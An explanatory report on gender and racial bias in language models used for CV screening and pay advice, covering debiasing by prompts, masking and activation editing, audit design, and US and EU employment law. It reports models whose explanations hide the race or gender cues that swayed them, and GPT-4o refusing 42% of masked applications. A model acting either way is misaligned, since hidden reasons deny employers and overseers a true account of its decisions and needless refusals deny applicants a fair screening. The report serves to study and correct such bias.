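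*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) divided occupations into male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced groups, and concluded that gender bias had largely come under control in recent models such as the GPT-4 series. The much newer models in the Bocconi study still showed a gender pattern, perhaps because it is strongest in jobs held almost entirely by one sex. A broad category of male-dominated jobs would include many in which women hold a quarter or a third of the posts.

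The same paper found that LLaMA-1, a model from 2023, favoured women in female-dominated occupations, and suggested that the model might be counterbalancing society's biases. The field experiments suggest that it was instead mirroring them, since human employers already favour women in female-dominated occupations such as nursing. The same preference would count as a correction in a male-dominated occupation such as engineering.

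### Pay

Stereotypes about pay don't cancel out across occupations in the same way. When the Bocconi researchers stated the candidate's sex, the models suggested paying women 1.6% less on average than comparable men. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79 a month, or nearly $950 a year. In occupations where men's and women's actual earnings differ most, the gap could reach about $186 a month.

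One likely reason is that men earn more than women in most American occupations, including many that mostly employ women. A model that reproduces the gender makeup of each occupation would favor men for carpentry and women for nursing, but one that reproduces pay gaps would favor men in almost every occupation.

The Bocconi researchers worry that a woman who asks a model what salary to request may take its suggestion as an objective measure of what her work is worth, without knowing that it would have suggested more to a man. Even a small difference could then lower her opening request.

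*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found pay differences of a similar size using 2,484 CVs and five models. The models' salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female ones. On a salary of $5,000 a month, that is $49 to $141.

These figures are not simply the effect of a name. The White man's version of one sales assistant's CV begins with "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)" and calls him a "strong, seasoned professional". The job history underneath is the same in each version. The study marks the name line and the adjective as separate cues, and a comparison between two complete versions combines them:

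difference between versions = effect of the name, title and pronouns + effect of the wording

A researcher would measure the first effect by changing the name line and keeping the adjective, and the second by keeping Daniel Hill's name and replacing "strong". If the adjective affected the model's response only when it described a man, the two effects would not simply add up, and the researcher would need to test all four combinations of name and adjective to see this.

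When researchers in the Bocconi study used a male or female name instead of stating the candidate's sex, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap. GPT 5.4 suggested more for women. A test that states the candidate's sex may therefore not predict what a model does when the only clue is a name.

The 0.98% to 2.82% range also calls for caution. The five models include GPT-3.5, which is several years old. The researchers generated some answers in a second run, including DeepSeek's for the senior CVs of Arab women, so a few comparisons between versions might partly reflect changes between runs.

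Press coverage suggests that the problem extends to negotiation advice. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a study of 86,000 AI responses by researchers at Harvard and MIT, in which the same candidate got different salary advice depending on their gender. Scripps News calls the advice "very different", which suggests a larger gap than the one to three per cent in the other two studies. Negotiation advice may leave more room for stereotypes than a request for a single figure, because a model can also suggest how firmly to ask.

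### Job suggestions

A jobseeker might ask a model which jobs would suit her before asking about pay. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), at the Politecnico di Torino, asked GPT-5 to suggest an occupation for each of 24 invented profiles of Italian graduates under 35. The job titles it suggested for men and women did not differ significantly.

With so few profiles, this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 treated men and women alike. Suppose there were 12 men and 12 women, and GPT-5 suggested management jobs to eight of the men but only four of the women. A difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in five, so it wouldn't be statistically significant, whereas a split of nine to three would be. The study could therefore have missed a strong tendency to steer men and women towards different work.

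GPT-5 did tend to describe women as empathetic and emotional, and men as strategic and analytical. This resembles the wording in the Bocconi CVs, and it could affect a jobseeker even if the suggested job titles were the same. For example, two graduates might both be told to consider marketing, but if the woman is told she is good with people and the man that he is good at planning, they might apply for different marketing jobs.

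A test of job suggestions also needs to compare industries, because a project manager at a charity and one at an engineering firm can have very different pay. Ullasci and colleagues found no significant difference in the industries GPT-5 suggested either, but the small number of profiles limits that result too.

### Telling models to be neutral or to favour women

The Bocconi researchers told the model to ignore gender, but this changed almost nothing. Carrasco Farré considers the result important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

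The bias may come partly from wording, which would help explain the failure. A screener told to disregard sex may still prefer a CV that describes someone as analytical to one that describes them as helpful, without connecting either word to men or women. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the models also responded to the label on an otherwise identical CV.

The researchers also told models to favour women, which made women's scores more than 20% too high, regardless of occupation. On a CV that would otherwise score 70, that is more than 14 points, compared with about two points for the original 2.7% penalty in the most male-dominated occupations. The instruction therefore replaced a small bias against women in those occupations with a much larger one against men.

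In mostly female occupations, the instruction increased women's existing advantage, as any uniform preference for women would. Removing the occupational pattern would take an adjustment of only a couple of points on the score, but a general request to favour women does not specify which way to adjust the score for each job or by how much.

The models could change their scores when asked to, but the two instructions gave poor control over the size of the change. "Be neutral" had too little effect and "favour women" had too much.

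### Why do other tests find a preference for women?

Many models in the previous section favoured women on average, while the Bocconi models showed almost no average preference. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the test format. Rozado found only a negligible preference when models scored candidates instead of choosing between two people. The Bocconi models also scored candidates, so we would expect an average near zero from his results.

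The yes-or-no decisions in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* are also reasonably consistent with occupational stereotyping. Most of the later models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which the Bocconi study also tested, favoured women by less than a percentage point. Such a small preference could easily coexist with a gradient from a penalty for women in some occupations to an advantage in others.

A study's choice of occupations also affects what it can show. The preference for female teachers that Gaebler and colleagues found could reflect a general preference for women, the stereotype that teachers are women, or both. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used entry-level vacancies at large companies, many of which are probably in shops and offices with a fairly even mix of men and women. Such a sample would reveal little about hiring for male-dominated jobs such as electrician.

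Wording may account for another part of the difference. Tests that swap names on a fixed CV don't measure any disadvantage introduced when a model writes the CV. Suppose a female name adds one point to a score, but the wording a model uses for women subtracts one. A name-swapping audit would then show a preference for women that a study of the whole process would not. Researchers could test this with the Bocconi design by averaging the label effect and the wording effect separately across all 98 occupations.

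Some results are harder to reconcile with occupational stereotypes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found only biases in favour of women when models screened software engineers, although most software engineers are men. The Mexican model preferred female finance chiefs, which also runs against the occupational pattern.

This may be because models have learned which occupations people think need more women. Companies and universities have campaigned for years to bring more women into technology and senior management, and much has been written about the shortage of women in those fields. Far fewer people campaign for more female truck drivers. Galos and Coppock expected similar exceptions among human employers.

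Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could use the same CV format and models to compare occupations with the same share of women but very different levels of public concern about that share. If the explanation is right, models should favour women in software engineering but men in a manual job with just as few women.

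## What happens when people try to remove the bias

An employer that has chosen a rule, such as equal treatment, still has to get the model to follow it. Writing the rule into the prompt is the easiest method but the least effective. The employer can also hide the applicant's gender or, with access to the model's internal workings, alter how the model represents gender.

### Telling the model to be fair

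In early tests, a sentence or two instructing the model not to discriminate almost eliminated the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions would still work in a prompt like one an employer might write.

The researchers took 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement on equal opportunity. One told the models neither to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups nor to favour them.

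The models showed almost no bias when the prompt contained little context. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's public careers page. With details from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across the realistic prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates and women. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

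Meta's careers page praises diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour these groups. But the bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages on diversity, and it also appeared with text from Palantir, a data-analysis company.

The simple test may have hidden an existing preference. In that test, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few candidates were close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. With the realistic details, the models accepted between 40% and 83%. If this is the explanation, the instructions never removed the preference. The study did not test this explanation, and it may not apply to the commercial models.

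The bias was also hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap in prompts with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a line about how competitive the job is.

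A fairness instruction also failed in the Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, in which models scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. Women's advantage fell only to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the instruction could have removed at most about two-fifths of the bias.

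The one wording Hoffstedde and colleagues tried failed, as did all four that Karvonen and Marks tried, and the Bocconi researchers' instruction to ignore gender changed almost nothing. A better wording might still exist. Newer models don't clearly follow such instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, still favoured women in the Japanese study after being told not to.

### Explanations that leave gender out

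An employer may not be able to catch the bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks took the conditions where decisions were measurably biased, searched the model's explanations for words related to race and gender, and had GPT-4o review them too. They found no explanation that mentioned either trait.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering, selected Black candidates and women for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than White candidates and men. For 63 CVs, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed the decision, and again the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

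One of these CVs described about 20 years of technical work, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When it was Todd Baker, the model cited the lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason to reject him. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter on its own. The bias is visible only when the two are compared, and employers don't receive the same application under both names.

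### Hiding names and gender

Masking removes the information instead of asking the model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace each name with a placeholder, women's advantage almost disappeared. This was bound to happen, because the man's and woman's versions of each CV differed only in the name. The result confirms that the models were reacting to the name, but it doesn't show how well masking works on CVs by real men and women, who may write differently.

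GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the masked applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer that masked names without checking for refusals could lose many applicants for a reason unrelated to their qualifications.

Partial masking reduces the bias less. For his Manhattan Institute report, Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a university place or a loan. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents gave each person's name and gender, and 54.1% of the time when he deleted the gender field but kept the names. The gap between women and men fell from 12.8 points to 8.2, or by only about a third.

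Deleting the names too would still leave other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested what a model can infer from a CV without a name. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with identical qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. To suggest the candidate's gender, a version might mention building computers for a man or baking for a woman.

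The models guessed the intended gender with scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Several weak clues can together reveal an applicant's gender even when no single clue does. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 when it saw only the candidate's languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Clues other than names also affected the models' decisions. When 18 models scored the CVs one at a time, the versions suggesting men ranked above those suggesting women in all four ethnic groups. Models usually prefer women when CVs include names, so masking names could replace that preference with one for men. When the models compared two CVs directly, the preferred gender varied by ethnic group. Asking the models for a short explanation first helped some and made others worse.

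A model could prefer the "male" CVs because it infers that the applicant is a man or because it rates a robotics club more highly than a baking hobby, and deleting names prevents neither. Tan and colleagues accept that some activities could signal relevant skills. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order for male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, which would be surprising if they were responding only to relevant skills.

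Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so most real CVs would reveal less. An employer could also delete the hobbies section and lose little. But it can't delete the work history, and in the Bocconi study a classifier could usually predict from the wording alone whether a model had written a CV for a man or a woman.

### Editing the model's representation of gender

Karvonen and Marks tried to make the model itself insensitive to gender. Each layer of a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier research had found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that texts about men tend to lie further along it than texts about women. If so, researchers should be able to find that direction and give every applicant the same position along it.

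They did this separately in each layer, for both race and gender. For gender, the steps were:

1. Give the model a set of artificial decision scenarios about men and women, and average its activations for each sex. Call the averages *m* and *w*.
2. Subtract *w* from *m*, and divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few highly variable numbers don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the gender direction, *u*.
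3. Find the positions of *m* and *w* along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model screens a real application, replace each activation *v* with:

v′ = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

Suppose the average for men lies at 6 along the gender direction and the average for women at 2, so the midpoint is 4. The formula subtracts 1.5 from a part of an application that lies at 5.5 and adds 2.2 to a part that lies at 1.8, so both end up at 4. It changes nothing at right angles to the gender direction.

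Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because moving everything to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Zero may be far from any position that normally occurs in a model, while the midpoint lies between two common ones.

Editing reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all cases and under one point in most, including with the realistic prompts. The directions used for editing came from artificial scenarios but still worked on real CVs. An earlier attempt by other researchers had roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but it worked poorly when the prompt changed.

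The edit also reduced racial bias based on clues other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, although the colleges also differ in other ways. Karvonen and Marks did not run an equivalent test for gender, using clues such as women's colleges or hobbies.

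To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. They also compared the share of candidates each model accepted when given realistic prompts.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
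| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little general ability, except the smallest, Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. The largest racial gap in the main comparison was 11 points. Even if the gender gap had been just as large, accepting everyone at the rate of the most favoured group, Black women, would have raised the overall acceptance rate by only about 11 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general. An employer would need to reset its cutoff and check that the edited model still picks good candidates, which the study did not measure.

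The method also requires access to the model's internal activations. An employer can edit an open model that it runs itself, but it must rely on the developer to edit a commercial one.

When editing works, it produces equal treatment because it gives men and women the same position on the gender direction. An employer that wants to favour one group as a correction could add a fixed number of points to that group's scores from an edited model. The employer would then know the size of the preference, which it would not know if it told the model to favour women.

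But gender may also affect decisions through something other than the gender direction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found an internal direction for expertise, and pushing a model along it changed how many candidates the model hired. Demographic groups differed in their positions along this direction even when their hiring rates did not differ. If a CV's wording affects how expert a candidate seems, neutralising gender might not remove that effect.

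### New preferences from experience

All these methods target preferences a model already has. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also form new ones. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills one job in each of 40 rounds. Each job has one applicant from each of four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player learns immediately whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

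The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how far each group became concentrated in particular classes:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy here measures how evenly a group's members are spread across the four classes of job. It is 2 if they are spread equally over all four, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 0 if they are all in one. Stratification therefore runs from 0, for no segregation, to 2, for complete segregation.

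| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If a model places a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds, it might keep choosing Tufas for similar jobs. With a 90% success rate, almost any first choice looks good, so the model has little reason to try another group. The groups' roles generally varied between games about as much as they did with human players, so the models were mostly not following fixed associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was more consistent between games, so fixed associations may explain some of its result.

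Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors did, even though they scored better on a standard test of social stereotypes. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw stronger conclusions from past results. In this game those conclusions were wrong, but acting on them didn't hurt the model's results because every choice had the same chance of success.

In another version, the groups did differ, with success rates from 75% to 90% depending on the job. When asked afterwards which group was best at a class of job, models were right 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because even a player who tried all 16 combinations of group and job class equally would have seen each only two or three times in 40 rounds. The models did make a mistake, though, in continuing to rely on so little evidence.

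Telling models to be fair reduced segregation somewhat, but rewarding them for diversity worked much better. Most models then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, though Gemini remained biased. A model has to consider an applicant's group to keep the numbers even, so this is not equal treatment. If the groups really differed in ability, evening out the numbers could also reduce the number of successful hires. Hiding the group labels should prevent the bias in this game, because a model can't form a preference about groups it can't identify.

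Real job applications contain more than a group label. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education brought most models close to random assignment. A screener that judges each CV in a new session also has no past results to learn from. The risk is greater if an employer gives an AI agent a record of past hires and their performance, because a model edited to remove inherited stereotypes about women could form a new one from a few bad hires.

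### What a sound test would measure

An employer should test the whole prompt it plans to use, including its own advertisement, company description and cutoff, and vary hobbies and wording as well as names. Bias can also vary with the kind of decision. The models Rozado tested favoured women for promotions and other benefits, but chose men and women almost equally for layoffs and other harms, picking men 51.3% of the time. An employer that tested its model only on layoffs could easily miss a bias in promotions.

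The results need to be separate for each occupation. Karvonen and Marks used only information-technology CVs, so their study doesn't show whether editing would remove a preference for men as carpenters or women as nurses. For matched pairs of applications, the margin of error depends on how often the model accepts one and rejects the other:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(share of pairs with different decisions ÷ number of pairs)

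If the decisions differ in 8% of pairs, an employer needs about 3,200 independent pairs per occupation to measure the gap to within one percentage point. A model can be tested on that many pairs, which would be impractical with human recruiters.

A test should look for bias in both directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does this by counting any departure from judging on merit, whichever group benefits. A test should also report how many decisions changed in favour of each sex. Some changes will be random. In the Japanese study, models gave identical masked applications different scores 17% of the time, even on the setting meant to make their answers repeatable. Submitting the same application twice shows how much random variation to expect.

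Even within one occupation, an average can hide unequal standards. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little average discrimination against minorities, but the model gave the same qualifications different weight for different groups. For example, if experience counted for more on a man's CV than on a woman's, a model could favour experienced men and inexperienced women while showing no gap overall. Testing strong, average and weak applications separately would reveal this.

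The employer should rerun a fixed set of test applications whenever the developer updates the model or anyone changes the prompt. Bone and colleagues warn that training meant to improve models' decisions can introduce new biases, so an update that makes a model better at judging CVs may also change which sex it favours. If the model has access to the results of its past decisions, the employer needs to repeat the test even without such changes, because the model may have formed a new preference.

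## What the law and developers' own rules require

The law forbids some of the four answers, even for an employer that can control its model. The main American statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination against any individual "because of" sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that you can tell whether sex was a cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes, as researchers do when they swap the names on a CV.

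A model that mirrors human hiring discrimination fails this test. If it rejects a woman for an engineering job but would have invited a man with the same CV to interview, it makes no difference that human employers often do the same.

Accurate group averages are not a legal defence either, even though some economists describe discrimination based on them as "efficient". Los Angeles's water and power department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court ruled against the department in 1978 because the statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. An economist who only simulates biased employers does not break employment law, because nobody is applying for a job.

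### When an employer may favour women

A preference for women is disparate treatment of men, and men can sue over it on the same terms as women. The Supreme Court settled this in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower courts required extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement but did not decide whether her employer had discriminated.

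The Supreme Court has allowed some deliberate preferences. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a county agency in California promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although he scored 75 in an interview to her 73. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court upheld the promotion because the agency had a plan to correct this imbalance and treated sex as one factor without excluding men.

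That decision doesn't cover a model that favours women by the same amount in every occupation, because the preference isn't part of a plan and extends to nursing, where there is no shortage of women.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans in 1979 and voted to rescind them in June 2026. The vote doesn't reverse *Johnson* or the earlier decision it built on, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). But Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

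Since 1991, Congress has also barred employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of sex. If a court treated a model's rating of CVs as such a test, an employer that added points to women's scores would probably break the law, even if earlier managers had underrated women. The employer can avoid this problem by replacing the faulty rating with a better one for all applicants.

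The law is less clear about a preference that nobody chose. Disparate treatment requires intent, and the court in the Workday case, described below, held that a software company's awareness of its tools' unequal effects isn't enough to prove it. A model that changes its answer when the applicant's name changes is closer to using sex as a criterion, but it is unsettled whether this counts as the employer's intent. An employer that audits the model, finds the preference and keeps using the model is in a weaker position than one that never knew.

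### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A rule that never mentions sex can also be illegal. This is called disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men.

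An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

The four-fifths rule is a rough way to spot a disparity. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to be engineers, and a model advances 320 of the men and 56 of the women:

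men's selection rate = 320 ÷ 800 = 40%

women's selection rate = 56 ÷ 200 = 28%

impact ratio = 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the rule flags the model, but a ratio above or below that threshold doesn't prove whether the employer broke the law.

The four-fifths rule does not flag gaps as small as those in the field experiments. It would also pass the Bocconi researchers' 4.8-point penalty if half of the men advanced, because the ratio of selection rates would be 0.90. If only a fifth of the men advanced, the ratio would be 0.76 and the same penalty would fail. Disparate treatment has no such threshold, so one applicant rejected because of her sex has a claim.

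Equal treatment can also fail the four-fifths rule. The employer in the earlier example, which invited only accountants with unbroken work records, had a ratio of 0.50. It would have to justify that requirement, and a woman could reply that a work test would choose accountants just as well and exclude fewer women.

An employer can't throw out results just because the ratio is low. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court allowed employers to consider fairness to every group while designing a test. It is therefore safest to compare screening models before real applicants depend on the outcome.

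### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. In the office's view, liability should cover only practices that suggest intentional discrimination, and selection procedures are presumptively related to the job. Few screening models would be illegal under that reading, because almost any model that compares CVs with a vacancy has some plausible connection to the work.

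Former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute.

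The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The EEOC plans to rescind its part. It sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that rescission would remove the standard method for proving that a test is related to the job, but would not remove employers' liability. Applicants and state agencies could still sue, and employers would know less about how to defend themselves.

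The government will also have less data. Larger companies have had to report the race and sex of their workers by job category since 1966, and the EEOC used the reports to look for signs of discrimination. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, says that the commission voted 2–1 in December to stop collecting the reports. They cover employees, not applicants, so they could not show how a screener behaved, but they could help an investigator find companies with unusually few women in a type of job.

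### The Workday case

The best-known American lawsuit over automated screening doesn't yet show whether the software discriminates. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

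In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed. She held that a software company can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated part of its hiring to the software, since employers could otherwise easily get around the law. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had given no facts suggesting that Workday intended the alleged effects. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether they were.

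The case has since grown to include claims of sex discrimination, which the plaintiffs asked to add in November 2025 along with three people, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to continue, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She also kept a claim that the software treats signs such as medical leave as evidence of disability, but dismissed a late claim of bias against Asian Americans.

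In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up that group and to reject wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, repeated rejections are weaker evidence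 of biased software, but such accounts can't replace a comparison of selection rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday has bias-testing data that might help answer the question. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that the plaintiffs can't have it, because Workday's lawyers curated the data and the results are privileged. So a company can test for bias, as good practice requires, without applicants ever learning the results.

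### Would a bias audit find opposite biases?

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool will be used. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

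The city doesn't require separate ratios for each occupation, so opposite biases can cancel out. If the model that screened the engineers also screens nurses, and favours women there as strongly as it favoured men in engineering, the combined ratios may show little bias.

| Job | Men invited | Women invited | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 320 of 800 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 |
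| Nurse | 56 of 200 (28%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 376 of 1,000 (37.6%) | 376 of 1,000 (37.6%) | 1.00 |

The model fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs but gets a perfect score in the pooled audit. An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which makes opposite disparities more likely to cancel out.

If a tool produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a good ratio even if its model strongly favoured one sex among the highest scorers.

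Separate ratios for each occupation would reveal the pattern in the table, but not whether it reflects bias or real differences between applicants. Telling these apart takes matched applications, which New York City doesn't require. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

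States disagree about whether unequal effects should be illegal without intent. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits AI systems built with intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove that intent. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

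None of these laws bans the use of models in hiring altogether. An employer that chooses not to use models is still liable for its recruiters' decisions under the same statutes.

### The European Union

European law comes closer to requiring exclusion. The General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below a model's cutoff clearly risks breaking this rule, and one whose recruiters almost always follow the model's ranking may too.

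The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for possible biases, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell candidates about the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

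An employer that adapts a general-purpose model to screen applicants may become a provider and take on a provider's heavier duties. The Act does not define fairness or set a maximum gender gap, so a company could follow the Act's procedures and still have to consult equality law to determine which decisions are allowed.

EU equality law already prohibits both mirroring human discrimination and an unplanned preference for women. It defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably on grounds of sex, and the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer can be liable without being at fault. Not knowing about a model's preference is therefore a weaker excuse for an employer in the EU than in the United States.

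Correction is lawful within limits that the Court developed in a series of cases:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women wherever women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule because a man could still get the job if reasons specific to him tipped the balance.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that allowed universities to appoint a less qualified woman over a better qualified man.

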